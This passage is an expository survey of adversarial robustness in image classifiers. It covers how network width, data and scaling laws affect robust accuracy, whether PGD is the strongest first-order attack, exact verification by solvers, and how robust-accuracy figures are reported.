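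### A CIFAR-10 network ten times wider

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a standard residual network with a version with layers ten times as wide. The losses in the last row are on the PGD examples used in training, and the accuracies are on test images with ε = 8.

| Training | Measure | Standard width | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean accuracy | 92.7% | 95.2% |
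| Ordinary | FGSM accuracy | 27.5% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary | PGD accuracy, 20 steps | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| PGD | Clean accuracy | 79.4% | 87.3% |
| PGD | FGSM accuracy | 51.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD | PGD accuracy, 20 steps | 43.7% | 45.8% |
| PGD | Loss on attacked training images | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

The training loss gives the clearest result. The standard network's loss of 1.11 corresponds to a probability of about 0.33 for the true class, and the wider network's loss of 0.0218 to about 0.98. The wider network also classified every attacked training image correctly. The standard network reaches 92.7% accuracy on clean test images after ordinary training, so fitting attacked images seems to take more capacity than fitting clean ones. But the standard network didn't collapse to a single class as the small MNIST networks did, so a network with too little capacity to fit the attacked images can still be useful.

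The extra width raised accuracy on clean test images by 7.9 points, from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy on attacked images by only 2.1 points, from 43.7% to 45.8%. The wider network is slightly less robust by Kurakin's ratio, which is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, because the ratio fell from 0.55 to 0.52. Accuracy under attack matters more than this ratio to someone choosing a classifier.

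The 2.1-point difference may understate the benefit of width, because a wider network has more capacity for robust overfitting. At their best checkpoints, the wide network and the smaller ResNet-18 that Rice's group tested differed by 3.5 points. The two networks differ in more than width, but the gap suggests that larger networks gain more when training stops early.

The table gives little evidence that larger networks are more robust without adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 0.8% to 3.5%, and even that gain disappeared under the transferred attacks described earlier. Mądry's group found a clearer benefit against one-step attacks, especially at small ε, but Kurakin's group found that the benefit reversed beyond a certain width.

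### Separating boxes instead of points

The usual argument for the capacity claim is geometric. An ordinary classifier only has to put each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, while a robust classifier also has to put the whole box of allowed changes around it on that side. A boundary that separates the images may still cut through their boxes.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, with class A examples at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a class B example at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.6, each example can move anywhere within a box around it. The A boxes reach up to a height of 0.6, and the B box reaches down to 0.4. A straight line that stays above both A boxes must pass above the point (2, 0.6), which lies inside the B box. So no straight line can separate the A boxes from the B box, although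 the boxes don't overlap.

A bent boundary can. Let the classifier compute

score = x₂ − 0.5·|x₁ − 2|

and answer B when the score is positive. The worst point in the B box is 0.6 to the side of the example and 0.6 below it, where the score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The worst point in an A box is the top corner nearest the middle, where the score is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. The classifier is right everywhere in all three boxes. A network can build the absolute value from two ReLU units, since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z).

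With thousands of coordinates and images, the boundary may need many such bends. The picture shows that robustness can require a more complicated boundary, but not how much more complicated it would have to be for photographs.

### Simple classifiers that are accurate but not robust

Nakkiran (2019) formalized this idea in theorems in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*. In his first example, the label y is +1 or −1, and each coordinate of the input equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. The simple classifiers are the linear ones, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5.

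The sum of all 40,000 coordinates has a mean of 800y and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign gives the right label more than 99.99% of the time. Random noise hardly affects the sum because the noise in different coordinates mostly cancels. But an attacker can shift the sum by 20,000 by moving every coordinate against the label, which makes the classifier wrong nearly every time.

Using fewer coordinates reduces the damage from the attack but also lowers accuracy on clean inputs. A classifier that uses one coordinate is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack. One that adds three coordinates is right 51.5% of the time on clean inputs but only 13.3% under attack, because the sum stays correct only if all three coordinates are correct. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier for this problem has a substantial error rate under attack.

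Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding solves the problem, because an attacked +1 still lies above 0 and rounds back to +1. The classifier is then as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness exists here only among the linear classifiers, whereas in the example by Tsipras and colleagues it exists for every classifier.

The rounding classifier is only slightly more complex than the sum, and it works for the same reason as the thresholds in the robust MNIST network. In Nakkiran's second example, the difference in complexity is enormous. The input contains a long string of bits and one extra coordinate, which is ε if the label is 1 and 0 if the label is 0. The label is also a function of the bits, but any program that predicts it much better than chance from the bits alone must run for a time exponential in the number of bits.

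A classifier can label clean data perfectly by reading the extra coordinate. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can set that coordinate to the same value for both labels. A robust classifier must therefore work out the label from the bits, which needs exponentially more computation, however much training data is available.

Nakkiran acknowledges that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature. He suggests a weaker version in which the function is too hard only for networks of a given size. His examples prove that too little capacity can make a network non-robust and reduce its clean accuracy. They don't show that this happens on CIFAR-10, where the wide network could fit every attacked training image.

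### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke tried to quantify the capacity that robustness requires. They measure robustness by a function's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of Euclidean change in the input. If a two-class score is 1 at some input and L is 2, no input change shorter than 0.5 can bring the score to zero.

Let there be n training examples with d coordinates each, and a family of functions with p adjustable parameters. The labels contain some noise, with variance σ². If a function in the family has an average squared error on the training data that is lower than σ² by an amount h, then with high probability

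L ≥ about (h/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. Functions that fit below the noise level with L near 1 therefore need p to be about nd. Merely passing through n points needs only about n parameters, so smoothness costs a factor of d.

The theorem assumes that the parameters have a reasonable size and that small changes to them change the function only slightly. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs and points on a high-dimensional sphere behave this way. A simplified version of the proof, with labels of +1 and −1 chosen at random, takes four steps:

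1. By isoperimetry, one fixed function can't equal +1 on a good share of inputs and −1 on another good share. At least one of the shares must be smaller than about e^(−d/L²).
2. The chance that this function fits all n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A family with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The chance that any of them fits the data is at most about e^(p − nd/L²).
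4. This chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so nd is about 47 million. With inputs scaled to a length of about 1, a family of functions with 60,000 parameters could fit the data only if L were at least about 28, while 47 million parameters would allow L near 1. The bound is nearly the best possible, because one can fit the data by placing a smooth bump of the right height at every training point, and storing the points and their labels takes n(d + 1) numbers.

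### What the parameter count leaves out

The theorem concerns regression with squared error, noisy labels and Euclidean distance. Bubeck and Sellke extend part of it to other losses and expect a similar law for L∞ attacks. More importantly, the theorem links the parameter count to training error and smoothness, not to accuracy on attacked test images. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between these quantities an open problem.

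The bound also applies only to functions that fit the training labels better than the noise allows. It therefore doesn't apply to a training run that stops once it reaches the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke cite the success of early stopping in adversarial training as a sign that this exception matters in practice. The bound still applies when a large network is compressed into a small one, improving by at most a factor that is logarithmic in the large network's size.

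Applying the law to real images requires guessing their effective dimension, because natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke take values between 15 and 150, which implies that a robust network needs 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. Mądry's robust networks needed between 2 × 10⁵ and 3 × 10⁶. The ranges overlap, but this is a weak test of the law because the guessed dimension spans a factor of ten, and robust accuracy had already jumped to 90% in networks smaller than the predicted minimum.

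The guess at the effective dimension matters even more for ImageNet, which has 1.4 × 10⁷ images. If its effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels, the law requires 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust ImageNet networks in 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so Bubeck and Sellke suggested that they might be too small. But they also mention an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would require only 5.6 × 10⁸ parameters, and some of those networks already had that many. They describe the comparison as highly speculative.

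Later work generalizes the theorem but does not settle this question. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the isoperimetry assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers functions with several outputs, such as classifiers, and training examples that depend on one another.

### Data as the bottleneck

A rival explanation is that robust classifiers are no harder to represent but need more examples to learn. Schmidt and colleagues proposed this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), after observing that the gap between training and test performance is larger under attack than on clean images. They also proved that, for two classes with Gaussian noise, learning to resist L∞ attacks can take on the order of √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, where d is the input dimension.

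Suppose, for example, that an input has 10,000 coordinates, each equal to +1 or −1 plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The signs follow a fixed pattern for one class and the reverse pattern for the other. Without access to the pattern, the learner uses a single labelled example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. On new inputs, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, and the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

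An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.5 can lower the margin by half the sum of the absolute weights. Most of each weight is noise from the single example, so the sum is about 40,700. The attacker therefore lowers the margin by about 20,300, and the classifier is nearly always wrong.

If the learner averages ten labelled examples instead, much of the noise in the weights cancels. The sum of the absolute weights falls to about 15,100, so the attacker can reduce the margin by only 7,500. The remaining margin averages 2,500 with a standard deviation of about 940, and the classifier is right about 99.6% of the time under attack. Both classifiers are linear and have 10,000 weights, so the whole improvement comes from the additional examples.

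Nakkiran lists lack of data, lack of computing power for learning and lack of capacity as separate hypotheses, and says more than one can be true. The CIFAR-10 results fit the data explanation better once the network is large. Mądry's wide network fitted every attacked training image but failed on more than half of the attacked test images, so it generalised poorly. The extra images in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiment added 12.7 points, six times as much as Mądry's group gained by making the network ten times wider.

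### Where extra width helps

Two papers from 2021 found that width isn't always useful. One of them, *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, by Boxi Wu, Jinghui Chen and others, divides robust accuracy into clean accuracy and stability, which is how often the network's answer stays the same under attack. Wider networks had better clean accuracy but worse stability, so their robust accuracy improved less than expected. Mądry's networks follow the same pattern, as the attack lowered the standard network's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points and the wide network's by 41.5.

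The proposed remedy is to penalise instability more strongly in wider networks by raising the weight β in TRADES. A comparison that keeps β fixed as width grows may therefore underestimate how robust the wider network can be.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Hanxun Huang, Yisen Wang and others studied how the distribution of parameters across a network affects its robustness. A residual network for CIFAR-10 has several stages that work at successively lower resolutions, with the most filters in the last. They found that making the last stage smaller could improve robustness despite reducing the total number of parameters. The parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of robustness, even among networks with the same general design.

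### Scaling laws for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of network size and dataset size together. They trained eight wide residual networks, ranging from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Almost every run used each image only once.

The quality of the images varied too. They measured it by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when they match. Their seven sets of generated images ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. For images of a given quality, the loss on attacked test images followed the formula

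loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to a network that is too small, and the second is the loss due to too little data. E is the loss that remains when N and D are unlimited. Lower-quality images increase both B and E, so adding more of them cannot fully make up for their lower quality. The formula also predicted the results for two image sets left out of the fit.

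Training cost is roughly proportional to N × D, at about 7,822 operations per parameter and image. Language models need about 6 per parameter and token. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when a 1% increase in parameters would lower it by as much as a 1% increase in images. Solving that condition gives

best N ∝ budget^0.48 and best D ∝ budget^0.52

With a hundred times the computation, one should use about 9 times as many parameters and 11 times as many images. In this setting, model size and data should grow together, because either becomes a bottleneck if only the other grows. The balance depends on image quality. With the worst images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data, since adding more poor images helps little.

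The best earlier network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network. A network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more training computation to perform as well, which is often worthwhile because the smaller network runs faster. Their strongest result, 73.71%, came from a much larger network trained on 500 million samples.

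These runs also show that the law of Bubeck and Sellke restricts such training little. The largest network in the fit had about three parameters for each of its 100 million images, while the law requires a number on the order of the image dimension. This doesn't contradict the law, because a network trained on each image only once cannot fit the noise in the labels.

### The predicted plateau

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. Reaching Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best network. They estimated that many operations would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors available at the time.

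The measured runs clearly show that gains are slowing and that another ten points from computation alone would require a very large amount of it. The position of the plateau is much less certain. By the compute formula, the runs behind the fit used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the curve covers three orders of magnitude and the prediction extends it by almost ten more. A second formula put the remaining loss E at 0.52 instead of 0.48, but it has a similar shape, so the agreement is only a weak check.

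The plateau is close to the estimate of human accuracy described earlier. If both limits arise because some attacks change an image's correct label, no amount of capacity will remove the plateau. But the plateau comes from a long extrapolation, so the agreement could be partly chance. Bartoldson and colleagues studied one dataset, one ε and one family of networks, and expect better designs and training methods to change how much compute robustness requires.

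### Vision transformers

A different network design, the vision transformer, has since produced a better result. It cuts an image into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, instead of sliding filters over the image. Vision transformers had done poorly in adversarial training on small datasets. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained them on a mixture of real and generated images and reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 95.76% clean accuracy.

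Their experiments separate the effect of size from that of longer training:

| Network | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, earlier record | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Base transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Large transformer | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Base transformer | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Large transformer | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

At 2,000 epochs, using the larger network added only 0.86 points. Tripling the smaller network's training time added 1.21, and increasing both size and training time added 3.66, as one would expect if size and data have to grow together. The base transformer slightly outperformed a residual network with three times as many parameters, so design can matter as much as size.

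Changing the data had a far larger effect. The base transformer reached 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images, and 73.77% when nine tenths of its training images were generated. Some of this difference comes from overfitting, which early stopping could have reduced, but Wu and colleagues always used the final weights. Even so, no reported change in network size has raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by close to 17 points.

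For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues note that transformers already held the top places in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. The largest effort is *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), by Zeyu Wang, Xianhang Li and others, which trained a transformer with about a billion parameters on about a billion web images. It raised the record for robustness to L∞ attacks by more than 11 points. Bubeck and Sellke's higher estimate of the required size was ten to a hundred times as many parameters. The result shows that large gains were possible well below that size, though it doesn't refute their theorem. Because the network and the dataset grew together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

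### Language models

Researchers can test the same claims at much larger sizes with language models, although attacks on these models usually change or add words instead of taking PGD steps. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), by Nikolaus Howe, Ian McKenzie and others, compared models of different sizes from several families on classification tasks. As in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 results, larger models weren't consistently more robust without adversarial training.

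With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each example takes more processing in a larger model. A developer with few attacked examples would therefore do better with a large model, while one with limited computing power might get more robustness from training a smaller model for longer.

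## Whether PGD is the strongest first-order attack

Mądry and colleagues call PGD a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, which use only loss values and gradients. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD also withstands every other first-order attack, including those not yet invented.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. PGD runs from many random starts in the same box end at similar loss values.
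2. Other attacks that use gradients will therefore not find much higher losses than PGD does.
3. Practical attackers use gradients, because gradient methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning.
4. A network that is robust to PGD is therefore robust to practical attacks.

Mądry and colleagues present the second step as a conjecture and compare their restriction on the attacker to one from cryptography. An attacker with unlimited time could break most ciphers by trying every key. Cryptographers therefore usually assume a polynomially bounded adversary, whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Mądry's group limits the attacker's information instead, because researchers know little about how much computation many machine-learning problems require.

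The cryptographic restriction covers every algorithm that is fast enough, whatever its method, while the first-order restriction leaves out fast attacks that ignore gradients. Cryptographers can also often prove that breaking a scheme would solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem, such as how to factor large numbers quickly, but nothing comparable would follow from an attack that beat PGD. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, an overview of a competition between attacks and defences, draws a different lesson from cryptography, that the real test of a model is how well it withstands attacks designed specifically for it.

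The paper's claimed guarantee also varies between versions. It covers "any adversary" in the preprint's abstract, but "a well-defined class of adversaries" in the abstract for ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. A later revision of the preprint keeps the broader wording. The group was more careful in its slides for a talk, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, warning that much better attacks could exist where first-order methods can't easily reach them.

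### The loss-concentration experiments

The evidence for the first step comes from two experiments by Mądry and colleagues. In one, they ran PGD 20 times on each of several images and recorded the loss at every step. The loss rose in much the same way in each run and soon levelled off. In the other, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks.

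The runs found more than one maximum. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly perpendicular. For MNIST with ε = 0.3, two random points are typically about 6.9 apart in Euclidean distance, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

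These experiments can easily miss a rare higher maximum. Suppose PGD reaches such a maximum only if 20 particular pixels all start in the upper half of their ranges. About one start in a million meets this condition, so there is a 91% chance that 100,000 starts would all miss the maximum. Five images are also a small sample. If one image in 20 had a much higher maximum that PGD could find, a sample of five would contain no such image 77% of the time.

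Similar final losses can also mean that every run fails in the same way. Take an image with 3,072 values and three classes: the true one and two wrong ones, A and B. Let m be the average change to the values as a fraction of ε, so that m lies between −1 and 1, and suppose that

logit of A − logit of the true class = −3 + 3.5m

logit of B − logit of the true class = −0.5 − 0.4m

At the original image, m is 0 and B is the closer rival. Cross-entropy rises faster if m falls, so PGD lowers every value until m = −1, where the loss is 0.65 and the label is still correct. At m = 1 the loss is 1.12 and the network misclassifies the image as A, but PGD reaches that point only if it starts with m above about 0.085. This practically never happens with a uniform random start, because the values mostly cancel and m has a standard deviation of only 0.01. All 100,000 runs would therefore end at a loss of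 0.65, although the maximum is 1.12.

### Two networks opened to attack

Outside researchers could test the claim on networks the group had trained. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues invited anyone to attack two PGD-trained networks, one with ε = 0.3 in *MNIST challenge* (2017) and a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8 in *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017). They kept the weights secret at first, so entrants had to use transfer attacks. They released the weights in late 2017 and then kept a ranking of white-box attacks.

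The table shows selected white-box results for MNIST:

| Attack | Submitted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| Logit difference, best target label for each image | May 2018 | 88.85% |
| MultiTargeted (aims at each wrong class in turn) | August 2019 | 88.36% |
| Square Attack (random search without gradients) | January 2020 | 88.25% |
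| PGD from output-diversified starts | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack (lowest accuracy) | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Running PGD with fifty restarts instead of one lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, to 89.62%. New attacks over nearly four years lowered it by another 1.62 points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images, to 88.00%. That is 1.3 points below the 89.3% in the original paper, but the challenge used a separately trained network, so 89.62% is the fairer baseline.

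On CIFAR-10, one run of 20-step PGD left the challenge network with 47.04% accuracy. In August 2018, ten restarts lowered this to 45.21%, and an entry called the Distributionally Adversarial Attack lowered it to 44.71%. Restarts alone account for 1.83 of the 2.33 points lost. The 44.71% is 1.1 points below the paper's 45.8%, which was again measured on a different network.

These results fit the conjecture fairly well, since the conjecture is only that other first-order attacks won't do significantly better. Plain PGD might have closed most of the remaining gap with more computation. The tuned attack with 1,800 starts mentioned earlier reached 88.21% on what is probably the same MNIST network. Much of the newer attacks' advantage may therefore come from finding the same weaknesses with less computation.

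Other entries are harder to reconcile with the inference that a network robust to gradient-based attackers is also robust to practical ones. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered accuracy 1.37 points further than PGD with 50 restarts. Mądry and colleagues had expected the guarantee to be even stronger against attackers without direct access to the network. During the secret phase of the MNIST challenge, AdvGAN, which trains a second network to generate the perturbations, lowered accuracy to 92.76%. The organisers' own best transfer attack had lowered it only to 96.08%. AdvGAN's result was within a quarter of a point of that of a single PGD run with full access to the weights.

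### One gradient, several possible targets

The attacks that aim at particular classes have access to the same gradients as PGD but combine them differently. Let y be the true class, let zⱼ be the logit of class j, and let pⱼ be its probability. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the pixels is

∇L = sum over wrong classes j of pⱼ · ∇(zⱼ − z_y)

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of directions, each of which helps one wrong class overtake the true one. The wrong classes with the highest predicted probability get the most weight. However, an attack needs only one wrong class to overtake the true one to cause an error.

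Suppose the leading wrong class has a probability of 0.2, and raising a certain pixel increases its logit difference at a rate of 1. Three other wrong classes have probabilities of 0.1 each, and raising the pixel lowers their logit differences at a rate of 1. The slope of cross-entropy is the sum of these rates weighted by probability, 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so an attack on cross-entropy lowers the pixel. A margin loss that uses only the leading wrong class's logit difference has a slope of 1, so an attack on it raises the pixel. If the leading class is the easiest to reach, the attack on the margin loss uses its limited budget better.

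But the leading class isn't always the easiest to reach. In the example with classes A and B, a margin loss would start with B, which can never overtake the true class. A separate run against A raises its logit difference from −3 to 0.5 and causes an error without needing a lucky start. Running the attack against every wrong class, as BETA does, takes more computation but doesn't depend on guessing which class to target.

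The results on Mądry's networks agree with this. Replacing cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss made PGD slightly weaker. Accuracy was 93.04% instead of 92.52% on the MNIST challenge network with 100 steps, and 47.76% instead of 47.04% on the CIFAR-10 one with 20 steps. Attacks aimed at particular classes worked better. In the original paper, Mądry and colleagues list a targeted attack that left 92.7% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 93.2% for ordinary PGD with the same number of steps and starts. The two class-specific entries in the ranking also beat PGD with 50 restarts, though they may have used more computation.

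The conjecture concerns attackers who use gradients of "the loss function", so whether these attacks count against it depends on which losses that phrase includes. If it means only cross-entropy, the conjecture does not cover attacks on logit differences, and robustness to PGD gives no assurance against them. If it means any loss, the conjecture covers these attacks, but PGD on cross-entropy is then only close to the strongest attack.

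Adding another attack lowers measured accuracy less when the evaluation already includes several strong ones. RobustBench lists a large CIFAR-10 network with 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding MultiTargeted lowers this to 66.56%.

### Checking PGD against the exact answer

Different attacks can give similar robust accuracy because they miss the same adversarial examples. For small networks, a solver can determine whether any allowed change to an input causes an error, which gives the exact robust accuracy.

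Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the question into a set of linear inequalities with on–off switches. Take a ReLU unit with input x and output y, and suppose x must lie between l < 0 and u > 0 for every image in the box. The following conditions then describe the unit exactly, where the switch a is either 0 or 1:

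y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ ua, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

The first and third conditions force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal x when a = 1. A unit whose input stays positive or stays negative throughout the box needs no switch. The solver then looks for an image in the box where some wrong class scores higher than the true one. If it proves that no such image exists, the network is robust to every attack within the box.

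This worked for a PGD-trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units. On average, only 55 of the 400 units needed a switch, and each image took less than four seconds. With ε = 0.1, PGD caused errors on 9.03% of test images, while the exact share of vulnerable images was 9.74%. PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.71 percentage points because it missed 71 of the 974 vulnerable images.

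The exact error rate is less certain for a PGD-trained convolutional network. PGD found errors on 4.10% of images and the solver found them on 4.21%, but the solver ran out of time on another 3%, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 4.21% to 7.21%.

PGD does worse at larger limits, at least on networks with certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Tjeng and colleagues checked four such MNIST networks of the same design:

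| ε | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when even the nearest one lay close to the limit. Such examples probably occupy a small part of the box, so they are harder to find. The table doesn't show how far PGD falls short on Mądry's network at ε = 0.3, because that network was trained by a different method. But it suggests that the small gap at ε = 0.1 may not hold at larger limits.

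In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) studied the related question of how far away the nearest adversarial example is. They used Reluplex, a solver for ReLU networks, and narrowed down the distance by binary search. Their network had three layers with 24 hidden units in each, and they trained one copy normally and another on PGD examples. They tested ten digits with nine wrong labels each, for 90 cases per network.

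The study tested Carlini and Wagner's attack rather than PGD, but that attack also follows gradients. On the PGD-trained copy, the solver finished 81 cases under the L∞ norm. Across these cases, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.211 for the attack and 0.193 for the true minimum. With ε = 0.2, an evaluation would wrongly count an image as robust if the attack needed a change of 0.211 but 0.193 was enough to fool the network.

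The study concludes that the result supports the universality hypothesis, because the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. Its harder cases support a more cautious view. For one digit, a 9, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller than the change the attack found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the best adversarial example and then settled at a worse one. Starting with a random step didn't help significantly, but starting with a small step towards the known best example led gradient descent straight to it. The same failure occurs in the example with classes A and B, where random starts all lead to the wrong place.

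The same experiment is also good evidence that PGD training works. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example rose from 0.039 to 0.165, although the distance fell in seven of them. Carlini and colleagues also found that the attack's adversarial examples were about 12% farther away than the nearest ones on both networks, so training hadn't just made adversarial examples harder to find. These proofs cover only ten digits on a tiny network, and no solver has given an exact answer for a network anywhere near as large as Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network.

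### The L2 failure on MNIST

PGD fails most clearly on the MNIST network from the original paper when the attack uses an L2 limit instead of the L∞ limit used in training. In the first version of the paper, Mądry and colleagues reported that the network kept "quite good accuracy" against L2 changes of length 4.5. They noted that changes this large could confuse even people.

Mądry and colleagues retract this claim in the later revision. They point out that changes of that size would alter the correct label of some images, so real robustness to them is implausible. They also tried the Decision Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Under 2,000 steps of this attack, the network was far more vulnerable than it had appeared under PGD. They credit two later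 papers, by Schott and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, with finding that PGD overestimates the network's L2 robustness. The network was still more robust under L2 than one trained normally.

The likely cause is the thresholding in the network's first layer. By subtracting one thresholded copy of the image from another, the next layer can compute

max(0, x − 0.4) − max(0, x − 0.6)

for a pixel of value x. The result is 0 up to x = 0.4, rises to 0.2 at x = 0.6 and stays there. It is therefore flat for both black and white pixels, and the gradient is zero at both.

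This protection is real against an L∞ attacker with ε = 0.3, because a black pixel can rise only to 0.3 and a white one can fall only to 0.7, so neither reaches the sloping part. Mądry's network uses less tidy thresholds, but its accuracy drops sharply just above ε = 0.3, which is consistent with this explanation.

An L2 attacker can concentrate the whole allowed change on a few pixels. Changing 20 pixels from black to white has an L2 length of √20 ≈ 4.47, just within the limit of 4.5, and could add a short stroke to a digit. PGD can't find such a change because the gradient is zero for every black pixel. A random start doesn't help much. If it spreads a change of length 4.5 over 784 pixels, a typical pixel moves by only 0.16, and about four of 600 black pixels rise above 0.4. An attack that tries changes and looks only at the predicted label doesn't use the gradient, so flat regions don't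 stop it in the same way.

This result is consistent with the conjecture, which says only that other gradient-based attacks won't do much better than PGD. Restarts from random points would also have ended at similar low losses, because the same flat regions block all of them. But the result shows that a network can withstand PGD and still be vulnerable to a practical attack. The Decision Boundary Attack needs less access than PGD does, since anyone who can query the network can run it.

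### A narrower claim

The evidence that PGD is close to the strongest first-order attack covers L∞ attacks on PGD-trained networks, within the ε used in training. PGD with many restarts came within two points of the best known attack on both challenge networks, and within one point of the exact answer on the small network that a solver could fully check. That is close enough for training, which only needs attacks strong enough to push the weights in a useful direction, but it is less reassuring for comparing two defences whose scores differ by a point.

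Outside those conditions, PGD may fail to find an adversarial example because of the gradients rather than because the network is robust. A gradient-free attack is therefore a necessary check, even when the expected attacker has the weights. Such an attack can expose false robustness, as it did on MNIST. If it also fails, only a proof can rule out a stronger attack.

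## Accuracy under PGD as a benchmark

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method solves it quickly in general. Papers instead report accuracy under a specific attack, most often PGD.

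Accuracy under PGD can be higher than a model's true robust accuracy but never lower, because every successful attack is a real error, while a better attack might succeed where PGD failed.

### What a reported figure has to state

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group opened to attack scores 47.04% under 20-step PGD, 45.21% when the attack restarts ten times, and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The weights and ε are the same each time, so "robust accuracy of 47%" means little without a description of the attack. Besides the settings listed earlier (the norm, ε and its pixel scale, the step size, the number of steps and the starting point), a full description gives:

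- the loss that the attack raises
- the number of restarts
- the test images used
- whether the attack covers the whole defence

The last item matters whenever a defence is more than a single network. Suppose a defence smooths each image before classifying it. If an attacker runs PGD on the classifier alone, the smoothing may remove the perturbation and make the defence look strong. PGD can find a perturbation that survives the smoothing if the attacker computes gradients through that step as well.

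### Counting the worst result for each image

Suppose a network classifies nine of ten test images correctly, and three attacks give these results:

| Attack | Images misclassified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 50% |
| PGD on a margin loss | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 50% |
| Random search | 1, 6, 10 | 70% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 | 30% |

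As with restarts, an image counts as a failure if any attack succeeds on it, so the reported accuracy should be 30%, well below the accuracy under any single attack. Leaving out random search, which looks like the weakest attack, would raise this to 40%, because no other attack fools the network on image 6. If an untried attack would also fool the network on image 7, the true robust accuracy is 20%.

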